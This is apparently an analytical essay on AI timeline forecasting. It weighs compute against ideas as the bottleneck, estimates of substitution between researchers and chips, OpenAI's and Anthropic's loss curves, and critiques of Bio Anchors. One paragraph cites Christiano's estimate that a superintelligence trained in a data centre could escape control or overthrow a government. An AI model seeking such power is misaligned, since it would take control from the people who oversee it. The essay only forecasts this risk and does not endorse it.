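Experiments outside the computer take longer, and adding chips does less to speed them up. Cells take time to grow, and a trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that the drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, so a drug that AI helps discover now is unlikely to reach the market by then.

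In a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, 637 researchers said AI saved them about 7 hours a week, but nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helped less in the laboratory. These are researchers' own impressions, but a growing backlog is what one would expect if ideas no longer limited progress.

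Automated laboratories can reduce some of the delay from real-world experiments. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes machines that test battery chemistry and cancer therapies around the clock. A reliable machine that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. Automated laboratories can also run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten the time a culture takes to grow.

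Simulating a new drug's effects raises the same problem as simulating customers, because scientists need real trials to find out where the simulator is wrong.

Covid vaccines show that these delays are hard to eliminate but can be greatly reduced. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took up almost all of that period, so faster design would have saved very little time. But vaccines had usually taken many years, and companies and regulators cut this to eleven months by overlapping the stages, recruiting huge trials and building factories before they had results. AI could help with such planning, though much of the speed came from money and political urgency.

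Even the supply of compute depends on construction. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the chips running. By its figures, this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The estimate covers a company's whole stock of chips, so the largest training run could keep growing at its usual rate for a while by using a bigger share of that stock.

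### Erdil and Barnett on broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic version of this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, because explicit research has contributed less to growth than people assume. US labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that public and private research supplied 0.4 percentage points of that, about a fifth. More equipment and buildings per worker supplied about half, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

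They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only 6 require abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involve work like handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They expect that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over many more routine jobs.

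The historical shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because research contributed a fifth of growth when people did it, and that share could be very different with a thousand times as many researchers. Erdil and Barnett accept that using AI only to fully automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, more than doubling the usual American rate. Their stronger point is that new inventions need factories, infrastructure and workers before they change much.

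Their predicted order looks wrong for AI research, which AI has sped up substantially while still failing at many ordinary office jobs. Patel's explanation is that AI researchers have quick, objective measures, such as loss on unseen text. Medical scientists have nothing comparable, so the prediction may still hold for them.

Erdil's timelines have shortened considerably. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, told Patel that there is a 10–20% chance of AI improving its own software by many orders of magnitude within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is much closer to Barnett's old date, though full automation isn't quite the same event as economic transformation.

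### Which date each limit moves

For AI that can replace the best AI researchers, the wait for experimental results is the most important of these limits, because nearly all AI research can be done on computers and the relevant dates are too soon for the latency wall to matter much. AGI must also be able to do work that people learn through long projects and contact with customers, so it faces some real-world delay as well. Robotics can add to that delay if a forecaster's definition of AGI includes physical work.

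People use "transformative AI" to mean either a system capable of transforming the world or the transformation itself. Cotra's dates are for when a developer could afford to train such a system. Slow trials and construction don't make those dates wrong, but the world could look much the same for years afterwards. Someone who expects the system in 2028, and thinks industry needs ten years to build what it designs, should expect the transformation around 2038. It could come sooner if companies had already reorganised around weaker AI, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

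Loss of control might happen before slow real-world experiments are finished. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. A forecaster who cares mainly about loss of control should give little weight to the length of drug trials.

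## Whether better ideas are themselves bought with compute

AI researchers test a change to a training method by training a model with it and checking whether the model improves, so more chips let them test more changes. If useful discoveries mostly come from trying many changes, the claim that ideas are the bottleneck is largely a claim about compute, and a forecaster who tracks chips is also tracking the supply of ideas. But if good researchers can work out which changes will help without much testing, ideas may come quickly or slowly regardless of how many chips are available, and compute totals will mislead forecasters.

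Shulman was close to the first view when he credited hardware with much of the progress in software. People who think AI still needs a breakthrough tend towards the second. Byrnes, for example, expects the missing algorithm to need very little hardware. The disagreement matters more now that AI does some of the research, because the supply of AI research labour could soon far exceed the supply of chips for testing its ideas.

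### Trading researchers for chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If a laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2, and if it uses 0.5% more, σ is 0.5. Researchers and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

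The difference becomes enormous when labour grows and compute doesn't. A standard formula is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. Suppose both start at 1 and K stays there. (The equal weights are only for illustration, and at σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 2 (substitutes) | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 (complements) |
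|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 2.00 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 2, a thousand times as many researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by debating each proposal, testing it on tiny models and running only the best ones at full size. If σ is 0.5, most of those researchers end up waiting for the same machines, and extra labour can at most double the laboratory's output.

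Automated researchers also need chips to think with. The number of copies a company can run is

copies = (efficiency of its algorithms × compute for running them) / compute per copy

so this kind of labour is itself bought with compute, though it gets cheaper as the algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A company can move chips from one use to another, but hiring more AI researchers this way leaves them with less to experiment on.

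### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the rental price of chips.

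When the input was raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when raw compute was replaced with the number of experiments it could support near the size of the best current models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

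The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP halves and a frontier training run uses ten times as many FLOP, the run costs five times as much. Over the decade, laboratories shifted their spending from wages to compute. If compute is measured in FLOP, they shifted spending toward an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. But if it is measured in frontier experiments, the input was getting more expensive and laboratories still spent more on it, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

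Whitfill and Wu don't choose between these versions. They have better data for the raw-compute version, but if it were right, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. The frontier-experiment version has a worse data problem. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. It also fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real share changed.

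The raw-compute result isn't very stable either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. In theory, a σ below 1 means that fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. But with equal weights, effort could still rise more than 300-fold before reaching that ceiling, and a thousandfold increase in labour would raise it about 16-fold. The size of a speed-up depends much more on whether σ is 0.89 or 0.1 than on whether it is just above or just below 1.

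The exact threshold does matter for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu's model allows one only if σ is at least 1 or ideas get easier to find as methods improve. They think the second condition is implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it's unclear whether they have to.

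### How big an experiment has to be

The share of compute that laboratories give to experiments should offer a clue to whether better ideas depend on compute. Whitfill and Wu's one-third comes from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, which implies that OpenAI spent nine times as much on everything else as on those runs. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because a training run that never leads to a product could count as training in one source and as research in the other.

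If Epoch AI is closer to the truth, companies clearly don't think insight can replace experiments, or they wouldn't spend so much on them. But that spending could go to a few huge experiments or many small ones. If small ones are enough, researchers can run more of them as chips get cheaper, even while frontier models grow.

Some past discoveries took little compute and others took a lot. According to Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, training its larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or three and a half days on eight graphics chips. GPT-3 used about 13,000 times as much three years later, so people could see that the transformer worked long before they could train one at that scale. Finding the Chinchilla rule took much more compute than the transformer did. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, some with more than 16 billion parameters, and then confirmed the rule with a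 run of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice GPT-3's total. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to these two changes, so even the biggest discoveries can differ widely in the compute they require.

Magic, a small company, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it didn't have 100,000 chips, so it could compete in pretraining only through better algorithms. It matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, which is around half of GPT-3's training compute and costs about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger then beat every public open base model at predicting text. Better methods replaced a great deal of compute in the final run. But the $0.5 million doesn't include the search for those methods, and whether better ideas are themselves bought with compute depends on how much compute that search used.

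Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones, a skill that would let insight substitute for experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. The factor doesn't affect their conclusions as long as it stays constant. But if AI turned out to be much better than people at this kind of prediction, research could speed up without any new chips.

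### Research on a fixed stock of chips

Scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage grows with compute, complicate any forecast of research on fixed hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, starts from the number that usually decides the question in models of such an explosion:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

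Each round of improvement speeds up the next if r is above 1, but progress slows if r is below 1. The historical r is too high for research on fixed hardware, because larger training runs produced part of the past growth in efficiency.

Davidson thinks the error is small, because he guesses that companies compare their new methods with fairly recent ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and another with better methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports that its methods became 3.3 times as efficient. To measure the gain on fixed hardware, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, which would make the gain 2.5 times.

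On a logarithmic scale, the gain shrinks by about a quarter, and so does r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Cutting them by a quarter leaves about 0.9 to 1.4, so the lowest would no longer be enough for an intelligence explosion. The real correction could be smaller than in the example, or larger if an estimate of r relies on comparisons over many years. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at constant compute.

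His correction assumes that researchers find the new methods anyway, which they may not if they can afford only small experiments.

*Updates from METR report*, by Davidson, argues that the speed-up at Anthropic counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, on which extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI in METR's judgement, while its training compute grew no faster than before. This doesn't test the milder view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

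### Automated researchers with a budget

Owen and Bye's test, in which AI agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments, is more direct evidence of whether today's AI can turn compute into ideas. The agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%.

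Access to compute was not enough for these models. Two newer models that already knew about the technique did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty was making a known idea work. This is only one technique, and a budget of millions might have achieved more than one of thousands. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that anyone who pays for enough experiments will make the discovery.

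AI does much better when researchers already have a clear measure to improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with an AI model that METR assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from better AI labour. These times include only active human work, so the pilot doesn't show whether the faster group also used more compute.

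### The fall in OpenAI's loss

The sudden improvement in pretraining during 2026 is a good test case because better ideas, more compute and AI research labour could each explain it. OpenAI measured the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

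The sevenfold acceleration after February 2026 comes from two straight lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to the released models, and the exact multiple is uncertain. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a range of about 4 to 10 times and says that scores on Epoch AI's capability index didn't accelerate as much. In a December research note, METR suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

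Part of the break might also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. OpenAI also switched to a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, its models would have appeared to improve less in 2024 than they did. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it couldn't produce the steep fall since February.

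The simplest explanation for the fall is more compute. It could also be that OpenAI used a backlog of human research, or that AI had begun to speed up the research.

gw argues for the backlog, followed by some catching up on compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud dates from about March 2026, right around the break. By gw's estimate, five to six months then passed before the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take perhaps three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping increases in scale, using chips it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have discussed it.

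A rough calculation supports gw. If loss falls as C^−0.05, about what Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, moving from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 takes about 31 times the effective compute. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows that much in about a year and a half. GPT-6.2 Astra came two and a half years after GPT-4o. Over the whole period, then, OpenAI's loss fell no faster than the usual trend would predict, and it looks steep in 2026 because almost nothing happened before. (The exponent comes from ordinary text and might be different for OpenAI's code.)

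If gw is right, ideas and compute were complements here, because two years of ideas barely lowered the loss of OpenAI's models until the company got a large training run to work. But getting it to work also took know-how, so a forecaster couldn't have used the supply of chips to predict when the improvement would come.

OpenAI's post gives little support to AI-assisted research as the main cause. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the post says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI had already caused such an avalanche, OpenAI would presumably have said so.

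### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models on 4 December 2026. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, is at 0.237, and the company's best internal model was at 0.225 in November. Each company uses its own text and units, so we can compare only the shapes of their curves.

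| Models | Yearly fall before | Yearly fall since | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, released (break in February 2026) | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 times |
| Anthropic, up to November's best internal model (before and after April 2026) | 0.020 | 0.043 | 2.1 times |

The Anthropic rates are cruder than METR's fit because they compare only the first and last models of each period, but they show nothing close to a sevenfold acceleration. OpenAI also started from a very low rate of improvement. Its loss fell by about 1% between GPT-4 and o3, while Anthropic's fell by 11% between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is more evidence for delayed scaling at OpenAI.

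Anthropic's smaller speed-up is harder to explain that way. nostalgebraist suggested that the company's capability scores rose faster because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late. That may explain the scores, but reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't lower the pretraining loss. If the doubling among internal models is real, it must have another cause. AI-assisted research, METR's explanation, is a reasonable candidate, but one unreleased model is weak evidence.

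Bigger training runs probably aren't the main cause of progress at Anthropic. 机器之心 reports that, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less, including models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan says that better algorithms now account for most of the gains, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Both can be true, in which case a forecaster who counted only the final runs would miss most of the progress, but one who counted all of a company's research compute might predict it quite well.

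Like GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's models can have the same loss but differ in capability. The three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. So even a complete explanation of the loss curves would cover only part of AI progress.

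### What would separate the explanations

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute would explain the fall. If they lay well below it, better methods or data must have contributed. OpenAI could go further, and give Davidson the comparison he wants, by training its old recipe at the new scale and its new recipe at the old scale, much as Patel and Han did with public recipes and data.

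To tell human ideas from AI-assisted ones, outsiders would need to know when each important change entered the training recipe and who or what proposed it.

| Explanation | Old recipe with the new compute | Origin of the ideas | Loss in 2027 at steady compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | close to the new loss | unimportant | falls only as compute grows |
| Backlog of human research | well short of it | people, mostly in 2024 and 2025 | falls more slowly once the backlog runs out |
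| AI-assisted research | well short of it | mostly 2026, with a large contribution from AI | falls as fast as now, or faster |

A mixture is quite likely, and even a clear win for AI-assisted research wouldn't settle whether better ideas come from using more compute. To settle that, companies would have to publish how much compute their experiments used each year and how large the experiments behind each discovery were, which they are unlikely to do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that even people who could see the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

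## Whether the critiques point to later or earlier dates

Some critics of compute-based forecasts expect AGI much sooner than those forecasts suggest, and others expect it much later. The claim that compute is the wrong variable favours neither group, because it implies only that AGI may not arrive in the year when developers can afford the required compute.

If a forecast predicts that today's methods will produce transformative AI in 2035, a critic who expects a method needing less compute to arrive in 2031 would move the date to 2031, while one who thinks today's methods lack a necessary idea that will be found in 2045 would move it to 2045. The table shows whether each critique, taken alone, points to an earlier or later date.

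| Critique | Median | Spread | What the direction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper method will replace current ones | Earlier | More weight on early dates | Whether it arrives before developers can afford the old route |
| Current methods lack an ability | Later | Long late tail | Whether an idea is really missing, and how long the search takes |
| Forecasters always put AGI a few decades away | No change by itself | Wider | What the forecaster would believe without the model |
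| The dates restate chosen parameters | No change by itself | Wider both ways | Which way the unmeasured inputs were wrong |
| The requirement doesn't survive a change of method | Either | Wider both ways | Whether the old method would have stalled, or the new one gains more with scale |
| A FLOP isn't worth the same everywhere | Small change, except through the brain estimate | Wider by several years | Whether the brain estimate is too high or too low |
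| Data is scarce | Later | More weight on late dates | Whether compute can generate the missing data |
| Experiments and serial steps take time | Later | Fewer very early dates | Whether the forecast is about the AI system or its effects on the world |
| New ideas need compute to test | Later if growth in compute slows | Fewer very early dates | Whether insight can replace experiments |

Whether a critique points to a later or earlier date can change as evidence comes in. In 2020 nobody could say whether Cotra's chosen parameters made the forecast too early or too late, but the measurements behind the 2030 rerun later supported an earlier date. The rows also overlap, since an algorithm that learned as much as a person does from the same experience would both need less compute and ease the shortage of data.

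### Uninformative and too late

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says both that Cotra's estimate is nearly worthless as evidence about when AGI will arrive and that it is predictably too late. The imagined Open Philanthropy in his dialogue objects that he has to choose. If the method in Cotra's report would probably work with about the stated amount of compute, the estimate is a soft limit on how late AGI will arrive, much as Karnofsky argues, and methods that need less compute should make it arrive earlier. If the method might not work, or might need far more compute, the estimate sets no such limit, but it also gives no reason to expect AGI sooner.

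Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that", but he argues that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thinks Cotra's dates look too late given his own view of AI.

Yudkowsky can consistently claim both that Cotra's anchors are uninformative about when transformative AI will arrive and that her date is too late. A thermometer stuck at 30°C doesn't measure the temperature, but if it's snowing, you can tell from the snow that the reading is too high. Similarly, Yudkowsky's case for an earlier date can only be as good as his other beliefs about AI, and finding fault with Cotra's anchors doesn't strengthen it.

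After this concession, he can no longer argue that any estimate of the compute requirement must be too high because knowledge accumulates. Knowledge does lower the true requirement, but the estimate may have started far below it. Suppose the estimate is 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods and the true requirement is 10^45. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, the forecast is 11 years but AGI takes 21, even though methods improve throughout.

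The shortcut would also have failed in 1988, when someone using it would have told Moravec that AGI should arrive before his supercomputer date of 2010 because engineers can do better than biology. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight and admits that he talked that way when he was young.

### Deep learning or something better

He argued separately for an earlier date, saying that either deep learning would produce AGI fairly soon or researchers would find something better before 2050.

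The second possibility leaves a gap, because a method can be better than deep learning without being good enough for AGI. Let a be the chance that deep learning produces AGI by 2050. If it doesn't, let b be the chance that a better method appears by then, and c the chance that this method produces AGI in the time left. The chance of AGI by 2050 is

a + (1 − a)bc

With a = 30%, b = 80% and c = 50%, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 is 58%, so the median falls before 2050. If c is 20%, the probability drops to 41% and the median falls after 2050.

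AI's history doesn't suggest a high value for c. Yudkowsky himself describes a shift from programs that search through possible moves to statistical learning, and then to deep learning. Statistical learning was an advance, but it didn't come close to AGI. The winning entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to improve a single model by giving it far more compute. The next method might get closer to AGI, since far more people and money are devoted to finding it, but it wouldn't necessarily get there.

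By 2026 the argument no longer depends on the second possibility. Deep learning has improved so quickly that a forecaster can reasonably put *a* above 50%, and then *b* and *c* don't affect which side of 2050 the median falls on. Yudkowsky's conclusion now looks right, but this hardly counts against compute-based forecasting, because a forecaster using Cotra's model with the measured growth rates would also have expected deep learning to succeed well before 2050.

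### Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn collected all his disagreements with Bio Anchors, whether they made the date earlier or later, and kept its framework but put in his own best guesses as inputs.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run the model, relative to a brain | 10 times | about a third |
| Time for better methods to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
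| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Median | about 2052 | 2036 |

Running the smaller model takes 1.5 orders of magnitude less compute. Training it takes 2.7 orders of magnitude less, because a smaller model also needs fewer training examples. At 3.6-fold annual growth, the reduction in training compute moves the forecast about five years earlier. Only the slower fall in prices pointed to a later date, and Hobbhahn has since decided that he was probably wrong about it, because he hadn't allowed for low-precision arithmetic.

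He also had doubts about the model as a whole because it left out wars, pandemics, economic crises and unforeseen problems. His personal median was 2041, five years later than his version of the model gave. By December 2023, his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier. Later evidence therefore supported the earlier dates that his specific criticisms implied, rather than the delay he had added out of general caution.

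Kokotajlo kept the framework too. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, presents a 2023 written debate about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo had considered about half a dozen ways to forecast AGI, including surveys and stock prices, and thought Cotra's model, as extended by Davidson, was the best available. But he had lost confidence in the comparison with the brain, which was also Yudkowsky's main target, and in the idea that AI would need most of its training on long tasks. He thought that about 100 trillion predictions of the next moment might be enough if developers added 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (12 days) each. If each prediction counts as one second, the average horizon is

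(10^14 × 1 + 10^8 × 10^6) / 10^14 ≈ 2 seconds

As Kokotajlo remembers it, Cotra's medium-horizon anchor assumed an average horizon of ten thousand to a million seconds. His mixture therefore cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 5,000 to 500,000, which brings the date forward by 7 to 10 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

Kokotajlo also thought that tedious engineering and the companies' lack of conviction might be bigger bottlenecks than compute over the next five years. A critic of compute-centrism could have said the same, but Kokotajlo expected these problems to add only a few years to the timeline.

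### Erdil's doubts about the framework

Erdil gave even odds that, looking back in 30 years, he would find that Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. He would roughly agree with Cotra's dates if it had, but would expect AGI much later if it hadn't, because he saw no other clear path to it.

His figures imply that the median wait is probably over a century if the framework is wrong. He gave a one in three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one in five chance that it would exceed 175. Nearly all of those long waits must come from the half of his probability in which the framework is wrong. In that half, the chance of a wait over 75 years is therefore around two thirds, and the chance of one over 175 years is around 40%.

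Another forecaster could share Erdil's even odds and still expect AGI sooner than Cotra did. Suppose AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year, with a median wait of 13 years if the framework is right. The overall median then depends on what the forecaster expects if it is wrong:

| Median wait if the framework is wrong | Overall median wait |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 years |
| 13 years | 13 years |
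| 100 years | 31 years |

Yudkowsky thinks the framework will most likely fail because someone finds a route that needs less compute, which is close to the top row. Erdil thinks it will most likely fail because scaling won't be enough, which is close to the bottom row. Cotra replied that scaling deserved more than even odds because it covers many routes, from agents built on language models to simulated evolution. Erdil agreed that this was a reason to give scaling more weight, but still found it plausible that they were all missing something important.

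AI has since progressed faster than in Erdil's typical scenario and slower than in Kokotajlo's. Erdil imagined AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and it took two. Kokotajlo sketched a path to superintelligence by the third quarter of 2026, which hasn't happened, though he wrote the sketch quickly to give the others something to react to.

### Erdil's case for several decades

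By April 2025 Erdil had shortened his median for automating all remote work to about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would take ten or less. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, bases his argument mainly on revenue. He estimates that the world's remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year, and treats this as the revenue AI would bring in if it did all their work. If revenue at the chip maker NVIDIA kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach that level in 7 or 8 years. But Erdil expects the growth rate to fall by around 30% with each doubling, since internet companies' growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom.

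Erdil's forecast is as sensitive to an assumed growth rate as Cotra's was. He says the 30% affects the date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown implies a wait of several decades, but a smaller slowdown can imply a much shorter wait. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling, the wait is 26 years. If it slows by 20%, the wait is 15 years, and if it slows by 10%, just under 10.

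Erdil supports the 20-year figure with a biological anchor of his own. If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, all living people together perform about 8 × 10^24. He calculates that in 20 years the world could afford data centres with about ten times that capacity, and he takes this as a reasonable default for when AI's work becomes more important than people's. NVIDIA's data-centre chips provided 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second at the end of 2024, so capacity would have to grow 25,000-fold. That would take less than 11 years at 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's recent figure for growth in 8-bit computing power, though Erdil would reply that such growth won't last.

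The comparison with brains matters to Erdil because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. By his estimates, they are about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a topic online. He expects AI's advantage to keep shrinking as it automates the remaining jobs, so replacing all remote workers would take an enormous amount of compute.

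Erdil forecasts late dates partly because he thinks compute matters a great deal. He also thinks AI research needs compute for experiments, and that many important methods work only at large scale. In 2025 he gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for several months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

### The forecasts of November 2026

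Erdil and Kokotajlo debated again on 27 November 2026. According to Patel, who hosted the debate, Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

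Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and then earlier. In 2023 his median for automating almost all remote jobs was 2027, but by the end of 2025 he didn't expect AI to replace even programmers until late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that to mid-2028. An important reason was that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was that Kokotajlo now thought AI would need a time horizon of one year, instead of three, to replace programmers. The lower requirement was a judgement based on how impressive a new Claude model was, and at the new doubling rate it brings the date forward by only about six months.

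The November revision was larger. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down much. The most important evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that an internal index of the company's models had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 since, or 1.9 times as fast. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed, so the pace of progress due to AI is

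1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate

The AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group. The forecasters mostly took this as a sign that their model was too slow rather than as a reason to distrust METR's estimate, though they couldn't say which part of the model was wrong. Patel cites the same investigation to explain his own move to earlier dates, so the two revisions aren't independent evidence.

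Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and little new outside data. The compute part of this disagreement is about how much compute research needs, not how many FLOP it would take to train AGI. Kokotajlo also expects AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up, while Erdil has long thought that data would hold progress back.

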